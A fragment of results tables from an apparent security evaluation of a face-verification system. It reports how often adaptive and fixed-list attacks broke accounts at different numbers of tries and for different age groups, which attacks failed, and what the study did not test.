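| 50 | 9% (4% to 16%) | 12% (6% to 20%) |
| 150 | 16% (9% to 25%) | 58% (48% to 68%) |

| Further results and limits | |
| --- | --- |
| Effect of learning at 150 tries | 42 points (31 to 53); 45 accounts broke only under the adaptive attack and 3 only under the fixed list |
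| Age groups, adaptive attack at 150 tries | 18 to 30: 14 of 34 (25% to 59%); 31 to 50: 18 of 33 (36% to 72%); over 50: 26 of 33 (61% to 91%) |
| Attacks that failed | Replayed video, blends of two faces, and an attack designed for an older detector each broke none of the 30 practice accounts, so each could still break up to 10% |
| Forecasts | None beyond 150 tries |
| Not tested | Physical fakes; hidden or rounded scores; other thresholds and releases; owners under 18; twins; attackers who carry knowledge from one live account to the next; a second team of testers |
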